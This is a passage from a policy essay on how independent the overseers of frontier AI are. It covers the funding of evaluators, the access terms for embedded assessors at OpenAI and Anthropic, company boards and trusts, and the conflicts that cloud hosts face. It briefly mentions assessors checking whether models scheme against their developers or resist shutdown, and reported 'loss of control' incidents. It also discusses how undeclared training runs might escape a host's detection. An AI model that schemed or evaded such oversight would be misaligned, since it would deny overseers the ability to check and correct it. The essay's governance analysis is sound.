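This is strong evidence that the auditors' reports depended on their relationship with the plants, but it does not isolate the effect of payment. The new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid, whether anyone checked the readings and, later, whether auditors earned more for accuracy. An auditor still paid by the plant might have become honest for fear of the repeat measurements, and one with a guaranteed fee and no checks might have invented readings to save effort. A drafter who copied only the central payment might therefore not get the same result.

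Repeat checks would also be harder in AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but researchers still disagree about what a test of a frontier model proves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. An evaluator can therefore soften its verdict with less risk of being caught. As a partial substitute, a second team could rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of the model, but the developer would have to give that team access too.

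Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Objecting could have put those fees at risk. One case cannot show how often auditors give in, but they also cite research on financial auditing, which finds that such incentives systematically push verdicts towards what managers want.

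### Who pays the evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, is one of the best-known evaluators of frontier models. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It received $13.6 million in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff and is still much smaller than the companies it assesses.

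METR relies mainly on donations and refuses any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It also takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. The ban on employees' donations appears to be fairly new. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated forum thread, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such donations within limits. For example, senior decision-makers could not donate, and employees' donations had to stay below half of METR's funding. The stricter rule matters because employees often own shares in their company and would gain from a mild report.

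METR's donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that combine gifts from many people. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Having many donors protects an evaluator only if it can afford to lose the largest, which would be difficult if that donor supplied half the budget.

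Some people behind these donations have also invested in a developer. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, naming Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants funded mainly by Tallinn. This does not show that either man still owns shares in Anthropic or has ever tried to influence METR. But David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

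The effect of such a stake would depend on which developer was being evaluated. A donor who owned part of Anthropic might prefer lenient reports on Anthropic but have no reason to protect OpenAI, and might even welcome a harsh report on it. An evaluator could publish the share of its income that comes from donors invested in each developer, so that readers could discount its findings on one company without dismissing its findings on the others.

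Donors can also connect approvers to each other. The Audacious Project's grant paid for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND, a large research organisation. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models itself, also helps fund METR. If a rule made both METR and the Institute approvers, one approver would be helping to fund the other. METR could probably survive without that money, so the tie is weaker than a common owner, but the two would still not be fully independent.

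An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on them for access to their models. El Destape reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give METR access to their models and let it use them for free in testing. If one of these companies withdrew access, METR would keep its funding but could no longer test that company's unreleased models.

Evaluators also recruit from the companies they assess. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, and some of its staff have worked at Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees may hold shares they cannot sell for some time, and that assessors may hope to work for a developer later. More donations would not quickly solve this, because few people have the necessary skills. Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What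 is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR would therefore lose much of its expertise if it were banned from hiring from developers, but less if staff had to wait before assessing a former employer.

Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to have staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, test safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is important and urgent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem goes beyond the current fee, because an auditor may fear that an unfavourable report will lose it future business. Accenture can survive the loss of one client much more easily than a start-up can, but it also has other services to sell to AI companies, as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron.

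OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of four outside assessors in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Although the refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners were not simply looking for the best price, a company that has attracted such interest from a developer might want to keep open the possibility of a later sale. A drafter could prevent this by forbidding a developer to buy its assessor for some years after the assessment.

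### A common fund for evaluators

Anthropic thinks that in the long term, money for independent evaluation should come from pooled or government sources. Koivula and Tlaie had already proposed such a pool in 2025, an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of what they invest in general-purpose AI. They estimated that this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. Five such companies would supply $50 million to $250 million, so METR's recent commitments would no longer look exceptional.

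Pooled funding greatly reduces the financial harm one developer can do to an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns its entire income of $10 million a year from a single developer. If the developer ends the contract after a critical report, the evaluator loses the full $10 million. If five developers instead paid equal amounts into a fund and that developer withdrew, the fund would shrink by a fifth and the evaluator would lose about $2 million. However, the fund's managers could still withdraw all of the evaluator's funding, and they would have the same power over every other evaluator they paid.

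The evaluators would therefore all depend on the fund. If its managers came to prefer quick approvals, several evaluators might become more lenient at the same time. As with Crown patronage, nobody would need to persuade or instruct them. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. But they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. Although developers compete, they all benefit from lenient evaluators, and if contributions are voluntary, they can jointly threaten to stop paying.

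In Gujarat, a single pool paid every auditor in the new system, and their reports became more accurate. A common payer can evidently improve accuracy if it wants accurate reports and can check them. The people running the Gujarat scheme met both conditions, but managers whose budget depends on developers' goodwill may meet neither. Contributions set by law would make it harder for developers to threaten that budget. Two funds with separate managers would also help, because a change of attitude at one would not affect the other's evaluators, though it would mean running two organisations.

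Koivula and Tlaie also propose that assessors move to a different developer after a set period, as company auditors must in some countries. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting attempts at interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Rotation has a drawback in AI, because an assessor needs time to learn a company's systems and would have to leave just as it had learnt where to look.

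Governments might instead license evaluators. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed such a scheme in 2025 and helped draft part of a federal bill that includes it. California has since passed two laws on it, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A regulator could threaten to withdraw the licence of an evaluator that did so. But under a licensing scheme, developers might still choose and pay their evaluators, who would then compete for their business.

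### What the developers promised

Outside testing used to take place mostly near the end of a model's development. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that since GPT-4 the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release, with outside teams using their own methods. Such teams can find out what a model does when they question it, but not why. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a non-profit. A model that does well in a test of whether it resists being switched off may have learnt to do well in that particular test, and only its training records could show whether it had.

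METR accepted no payment for its part in investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three investigators spent six days on site. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave them only two days, then invited them back twice. The second and third visits depended on OpenAI's goodwill. What the investigators found in the first two days evidently did not deter OpenAI from inviting them back, but investigators who need another invitation have a reason to be careful about what they say between visits.

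In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for evaluators at his company on 12 September. Taken literally, this would let an evaluator read internal discussions, look up records and talk to whoever seemed to know something. METR wrote in October that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

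On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are embedded assessors, but their tasks and terms differ. The first three examine "alignment", meaning whether models act as their developers intend. Goodfire also helps to improve it. A "checkpoint" in the table is a version of a model saved during training.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | A limit on its work |
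|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
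| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Six weeks, with further access at OpenAI's discretion |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors had some influence over these tasks. On 1 October, Apollo Research published four claims about models scheming against their developer that it thought every developer should have to prove, and its pilot also covers four claims. METR can set its own priorities and repeat its experiments, but only within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. An assessor may choose good questions but be unable to answer them if the evidence lies outside such limits.

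OpenAI gives several reasons for its approach. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, says the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also argues that some investigations need long periods on site with sensitive systems, while others can rely on released models or public documents. It calls the pilot a first phase and says the assessments also support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a spokesperson said embedded evaluation has no standards yet and OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

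Some caution is reasonable, because an outsider who can read everything can also leak it, and because neither side has much experience of working this way. But the lack of standards is a weak reason for offering less than Altman had promised, because Anthropic had already pointed it out in September, when it announced its plans for Accenture. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but thinks the company has gone back on Altman's pledge, at least for now.

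### Choosing the assessors and the people they talk to

Each Transluce employee who takes part needs approval from OpenAI, which may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to know who will use its internal systems, but it is awkward for the company under assessment to decide which of the assessor's connections count as conflicts. OpenAI might see a conflict in a researcher's public criticism of the company, even if others thought that researcher was a good choice. A separate body could do the security checks, and published rules could determine what counts as a conflict of interest.

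Restrictions on interviews have drawn more criticism. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months at OpenAI, but may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. They can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone else at OpenAI approaches them, they must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

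The choice of interviewees affects what an assessor is likely to find out. Suppose 100 people worked on a training run, and five of them know about a worrying result missing from the official records. If an assessor picks 20 people at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is about 68 per cent. If the developer picks the 20, the chance could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, and the assessor cannot know which. Even without intending to hide anything, the developer may leave out all five because they are junior and it picks the senior people who can best explain the project. Letting assessors draw even a few names at random from a staff list would reduce this doubt.

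A rule that allows more interviews will achieve little if employees are afraid to take part. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson described as violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

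OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them, and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something important. To judge the case fairly, we would need to know what the employees disclosed, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI treats similar breaches unrelated to safety.

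Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made other employees wary of speaking to outsiders. The list of authorised employees in the November terms gives those on it clear permission to speak, which is useful after such a dispute. But everyone else can infer that OpenAI will hear about it if they approach an assessor, and that will discourage the people with something awkward to report. Employees would be better protected if they could speak to an assessor in confidence and the company could punish them only for disclosures to anyone else.

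### Redaction and publication

Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. During the assessment, OpenAI may also withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, creates security risks or is its intellectual property. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is using these grounds properly, because much of what makes a frontier model commercially valuable, or could make it dangerous, is intellectual property.

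Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings. But if an employee reports something that left no trace in the records, Apollo can publish the accusation only if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was important.

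Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a large omission because the newest internal models may be the most capable, and before release only OpenAI's staff and systems are exposed to them. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI cannot withhold them from its own directors.

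Under its terms, Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Committee, or it can raise a concern with the Committee directly. All of these belong to OpenAI or to the foundation connected with it, and no outside body can order OpenAI to hand over a record. Transluce's main protection is publicity. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and will describe its working conditions in the format of AEF-1, a standard for evaluators.

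How well publicity works depends on how much the assessor wants to continue working with the developer. Transluce takes no fee, although OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace. The two intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access and terms not yet finalised, so Transluce, like a paid auditor, stands to lose something if the pilot ends badly. Publishing the list of refused requests before negotiating the next stage would at least let outsiders see whether the terms got worse after a critical report.

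Less is public about the terms for the other two assessors. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI refers to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" for METR without defining them, and finds the description of Goodfire's access even vaguer. It also criticises OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms. Different tasks may need different access, but it is harder for an assessor to insist on better terms when OpenAI can point to another that accepted less.

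OpenAI has another reason to be careful about publication. In the week of the announcement, California's attorney general sued the company over a total of 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, that he said showed a "loss of control". Anything an assessor publishes about OpenAI's safeguards could help his case. OpenAI's lawyers now have a strong interest in how the company uses its right to request redactions, though that does not mean it will misuse that right.

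### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone considerably further with METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, so an employee who notices a problem can tell them without first checking whether she is on a list of people allowed to do so.

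METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. Anthropic may ask for removals only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged communications and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

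These terms apply only to METR, the one evaluator so far to reach the highest of Anthropic's three levels of outside assessment. Evaluators at the middle level get more information than those at the lowest and can publish without approval. At the lowest level, the biosafety non-profit SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. These reviews may still be useful to Anthropic, but a series of good results gives the public little reassurance if it cannot tell how many bad ones were kept private.

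A METR report from November shows that an assessor with deep access can publish an alarming conclusion. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. The report led to calls for new regulation, but readers could not check some of the most important reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", and writes that Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

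The report is only moderate evidence of METR's independence. Its conclusion was worrying but did not contradict Anthropic, which had been making similar statements about the speed of progress. A harder test would be whether METR could publish a finding that Anthropic had misdescribed an incident or released a model too early, and still keep its access. If it could, that would show that the terms protect its independence.

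Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but bank inspectors have legal powers and don't need the bank's consent to stay, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic could change the terms after a critical report or under new leadership.

### Reporting without a veto

None of these assessors has approval power, so their influence depends on whether directors, regulators, customers or courts act on their findings. Better access makes their advice more useful to all four groups, and would be essential if a law ever gave an assessor a veto.

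Several of the present terms would then be dangerous, because a developer that could shorten the assessment, reject individual assessors and decide on requests for records would have considerable control over a decision meant to restrain it. The law would need to guarantee access for a whole term and specify what happens when an assessor cannot reach a conclusion. Apollo's reports, for example, will include questions it couldn't assess. A developer that withheld evidence would delay its own model if missing evidence counted as a refusal, but if it counted as consent or was ignored, the developer could improve its chances of approval by withholding whatever looked worst. Some records will be too sensitive to share for good reasons, so another body, such as a court, would have to judge the developer's claims that records are too sensitive.

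Giving OpenAI's four assessors separate questions discourages them from copying each other, but even if each assessor had a veto, each question might get only one outside opinion, based on records that OpenAI selected. If Transluce missed a fault in OpenAI's tests for deception, Goodfire's study of the model's internal workings might still reveal the deception, but nobody has assigned Goodfire to look for it.

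## Boards, investors and cloud hosts as approvers

Unlike an embedded assessor, which can only report what it finds, a developer's directors can vote against a release, and its cloud host can cut off the computers that run the model. Both therefore already have something like an approver's power, but they also have closer ties to the developer than most evaluators do. Directors may serve on more than one of its boards, and the largest hosts own shares in the developers they would have to refuse.

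### The joint board at Microsoft and OpenAI

The closest real case of joint approval is the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2021. Microsoft described it in a paper for the British government's 2023 AI summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went to the board before its first release or its later use in a product. Staff from both companies documented for the board how they had found, measured and reduced the model's risks. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft alone then reviewed the finished product.

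Microsoft's description includes no members' names, voting rule or procedure for disagreements. Microsoft calls the process a review, which leaves open whether a refusal was binding. The two companies also wanted much the same thing, since OpenAI wanted customers for its models and Microsoft wanted to put them into its products.

The best-known challenge to the joint board's authority took place in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an investigation by *The New Yorker*, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The investigation found that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users there in 2022 without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied this but later confirmed it.

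Microsoft's earlier public statements had given a different impression. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That test could have moved to GPT-4 two years later, so both accounts can be true, but a reader of the 2023 statement would not have guessed that a GPT-4 test had taken place.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell the company's directors about the test. It also reports that in winter 2022 he told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

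Microsoft could run GPT-4 without the joint board's consent because it had the model on its own machines and nothing technical stopped it. OpenAI's directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what another approver had decided. A drafter could easily fix the second problem by having each approver send its decision directly to all the others. The first is harder to fix, and it is the main reason for the interest in technical locks.

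### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has clearer powers. It began in May 2024 as an advisory body. That September Altman left it, and Fortune (2024) reported that it could supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

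In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, each set conditions for not opposing the change. The conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

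Under these conditions the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco decides disputes over the memorandum. Unlike the Deployment Safety Board, the committee therefore has an outside enforcer.

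The text is less clear about training. It gives the committee oversight of both "model development and deployment", but mentions only a halt to releases. The committee could argue that stopping a training run is also a mitigation measure, and OpenAI could dispute this.

The overlap between the two boards is a larger weakness. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, although he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. When the restructuring took effect, the committee's other three members sat on both boards. A director who sits on both may discuss a launch with the company's board and then have to judge it as a committee member. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, but this is a weak threat when most of the nonprofit's directors would have to remove themselves.

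Both states tried to reduce the overlap within a year. Delaware required at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. California required the chair and "at least one current [nonprofit] director" to do the same. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. If he stays off the company's board, he satisfies Delaware's condition. In California's condition, "current" seems to refer to people who were directors in October 2025. If so, one of them also had to give up a seat on the company's board.

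In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI would probably not have picked someone who was about to publish that if it only wanted a board member who would approve its decisions. Still, he is one of several members, and he himself asks the world to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify.

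Few such results exist. In a 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He did say, in the version Fortune (2025) carried, that the agreements with the states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, but Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Almost a year later, the Not For Private Gain campaign (2026) still wrote that the committee "supposedly" had an approval right. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the attorney general the contract that creates this right, but does not require OpenAI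 to publish it.

Money and information also tie the committee to the company. The Foundation owns a large stake in the business and uses it to fund part of its charitable work. At a trial in May 2026, a lawyer for Microsoft said the stake was worth about $200 billion, according to Piedmont Exedra. If halting an important release cut the company's value by 10 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper. Committee members must consider only the mission, so they may not weigh shareholders' losses, but a member might sincerely believe that $20 billion for charity also serves the mission.

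The committee depends on OpenAI's staff for its facts. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the nonprofit staff and services without charge, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements about how much is reasonable. This protection is useful, but it cannot supply expertise that the company no longer has. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains. The three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October wrote to the committee that their former colleagues were afraid to speak. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff see risks before anyone else. If those staff stay silent, the committee could hear about problems too late to use its formal powers.

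### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left in 2024, so he does not sit on both bodies, but the two companies are evidently recruiting from the same small group of experts.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors but does not review models. Anthropic explained in September 2023 that the Trust holds a special class of shares, which lets it elect a growing part of the board and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic said that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority.

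This design meets one of Madison's conditions better than OpenAI's does, because the people who choose a majority of the directors don't work for the company or profit from it. But the directors the Trust appoints still join a board with ordinary responsibilities for the business, and they get most of their information from its managers. Nobody outside the company has to approve a release, so in the four-approver case, the Trust makes the first approver more independent but doesn't add a second.

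The trustees can also lose their powers without agreeing. Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to need the trustees' consent, but it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without that consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains more seats.

How much protection this gives depends on who holds the votes. If the threshold were 80 per cent, shareholders with just over 20 per cent of the votes could protect the Trust even if all the others voted against it. After a stock-market listing or a series of large share sales, there might no longer be a block of that size that wanted to keep the Trust, even if nobody had meant to weaken it. A high threshold is therefore most useful when the company also publishes how its voting shares are distributed.

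### How staff and an investor reversed a dismissal

Both arrangements depend on people being able to use their formal power to refuse. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive on 17 November 2023, but five days later he was due to return and most of the directors who had dismissed him were due to leave.

The directors said they removed Altman because he had not been candid with them. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified at the 2026 trial that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". By her account, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, soon phoned employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, the lead investor, offered Altman a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors resigned. Nover attributes the outcome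 to pressure from both staff and Microsoft.

Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote on the dismissal, but they changed its consequences. If the directors had kept to their decision, the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with few employees, while the same people did the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. McCauley had understood when she joined in 2018 that OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors. Although it protected the directors from being outvoted, it could not shield them from a staff walkout.

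Not everyone who signed the letter was taking Altman's side. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified at the same trial that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. According to a trial report republished by SarkariForms, she believed Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". An investor that is also the cloud host and a possible employer can therefore gain support from people who distrust it.

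Another explanation puts more of the blame on the directors. Hagey writes that they failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. The board might have held out if it had explained its reasons in detail and prepared the senior staff. Both explanations may be right, since the directors needed the staff's cooperation and had done too little to earn it.

Dismissing a popular leader is also a much harsher step than delaying a model. Employees who would leave over a dismissal might accept a delay, or even ask for one. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier". Staff can therefore strengthen a refusal as well as defeat one. Their finances matter too, since many own shares in the company. In 2024 it emerged that departing employees could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo,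 a safety researcher, gave up his shares to avoid being bound by such an agreement. According to Fortune (2024), Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back any shares and that the term should never have been in its documents.

The episode changed who sat on the board. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Tech Brew, summarising *The New Yorker*'s investigation, writes that Altman's allies now fill the board and that an independent inquiry into the allegations against him produced no written report. The jury in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit found for OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict is a reason to treat the accusations by Musk's lawyers as one side's case, though it did not decide whether the directors had been right in 2023. One accusation was that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without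 a safety review and told others that it needed none.

Weissman's complaint that the nonprofit had never imposed its values is therefore not quite accurate, because it tried once and lost. Its successors know this, and an approver that remembers such a defeat may avoid the next fight even without outside pressure.

### Who owns and hosts whom

Microsoft could play this part in 2023 because it was OpenAI's investor, host and business partner at once. Several other companies now combine such roles. The table lists the main ties known from company announcements, court filings and press reports. Ownership stakes change with every funding round, so the size of each stake depends on the date given.

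| Company | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27 per cent of the shares and a $250 billion order for cloud services (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion invested and a $30 billion order for cloud services (November 2025) |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion invested and $100 billion added to an earlier $38 billion cloud contract (February 2026) | $8 billion invested by November 2024; main cloud and training partner |
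| Google | Supplier of cloud capacity since 2025 | About 14 per cent of the shares, without votes (early 2025); access to up to a million of Google's AI chips (October 2025) |
| Nvidia | $30 billion invested (February 2026); supplier of chips | Up to $10 billion invested (November 2025); supplier of chips |

Both developers use all three of the large cloud hosts, and Google also runs its own Gemini models in its data centres. A law that gave the host a vote would therefore keep giving it to the same three companies. If one of them became more lenient, or made the same mistake in every review, at least two leading developers would be affected at once.

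On these figures, Microsoft also has far more at stake in OpenAI than in Anthropic. As an approver for both, it might approve OpenAI's models with little scrutiny and examine Anthropic's more strictly. Google has a different conflict of interest, because it gains as a shareholder and host if Anthropic does well but loses as a competitor if Anthropic's models beat Gemini.

An investor's veto can also work against caution. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had argued for a charter clause that would make the company stop competing with a rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and help that rival instead. According to Tech Brew, this was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent to stop competing in the way the charter described,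 but not to continue.

### What a host can see and stop

A cloud host knows a good deal about its customers' computing without reading their code. Hosts already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). They collect this data for billing and to prevent fraud.

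Software can use such records to tell AI training from other work. In one set of tests, with customers who were not trying to hide anything, it identified training correctly 95 per cent of the time across ten kinds of model. Ansari found no systematic tests against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when they divide a training run between hosts.

Accuracy of 95 per cent is also less impressive when undeclared training runs are rare. If a host runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training runs, and the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 95 of the undeclared runs and 495 other jobs. Only about one flag in six will be right, and someone has to investigate all 590.

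For a declared run by a large customer, the host hardly needs such software. It can tell from its records how much computing is going on, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. Confirming what a training run contains still requires access to the customer's code or data, or secure hardware that does not yet work at this scale. A host is therefore well placed to check whether a run is larger than the developer said, or whether the model's files are safe from theft. To judge the model's behaviour, it would have to rely on the evaluator or do its own tests, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's products.

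A regulator might not want to rely on the host's records alone. Belfield mentions a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared run would fail to answer in time, so the host would find it harder to conceal a run by a favoured customer. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which would protect the developer's secrets.

Stopping a customer is technically easy for a cloud host, which can suspend the account, reduce the number of chips or decline to run a model. Ansari notes that hosts use such controls widely. But a developer can move to another host or run the model in its own data centres.

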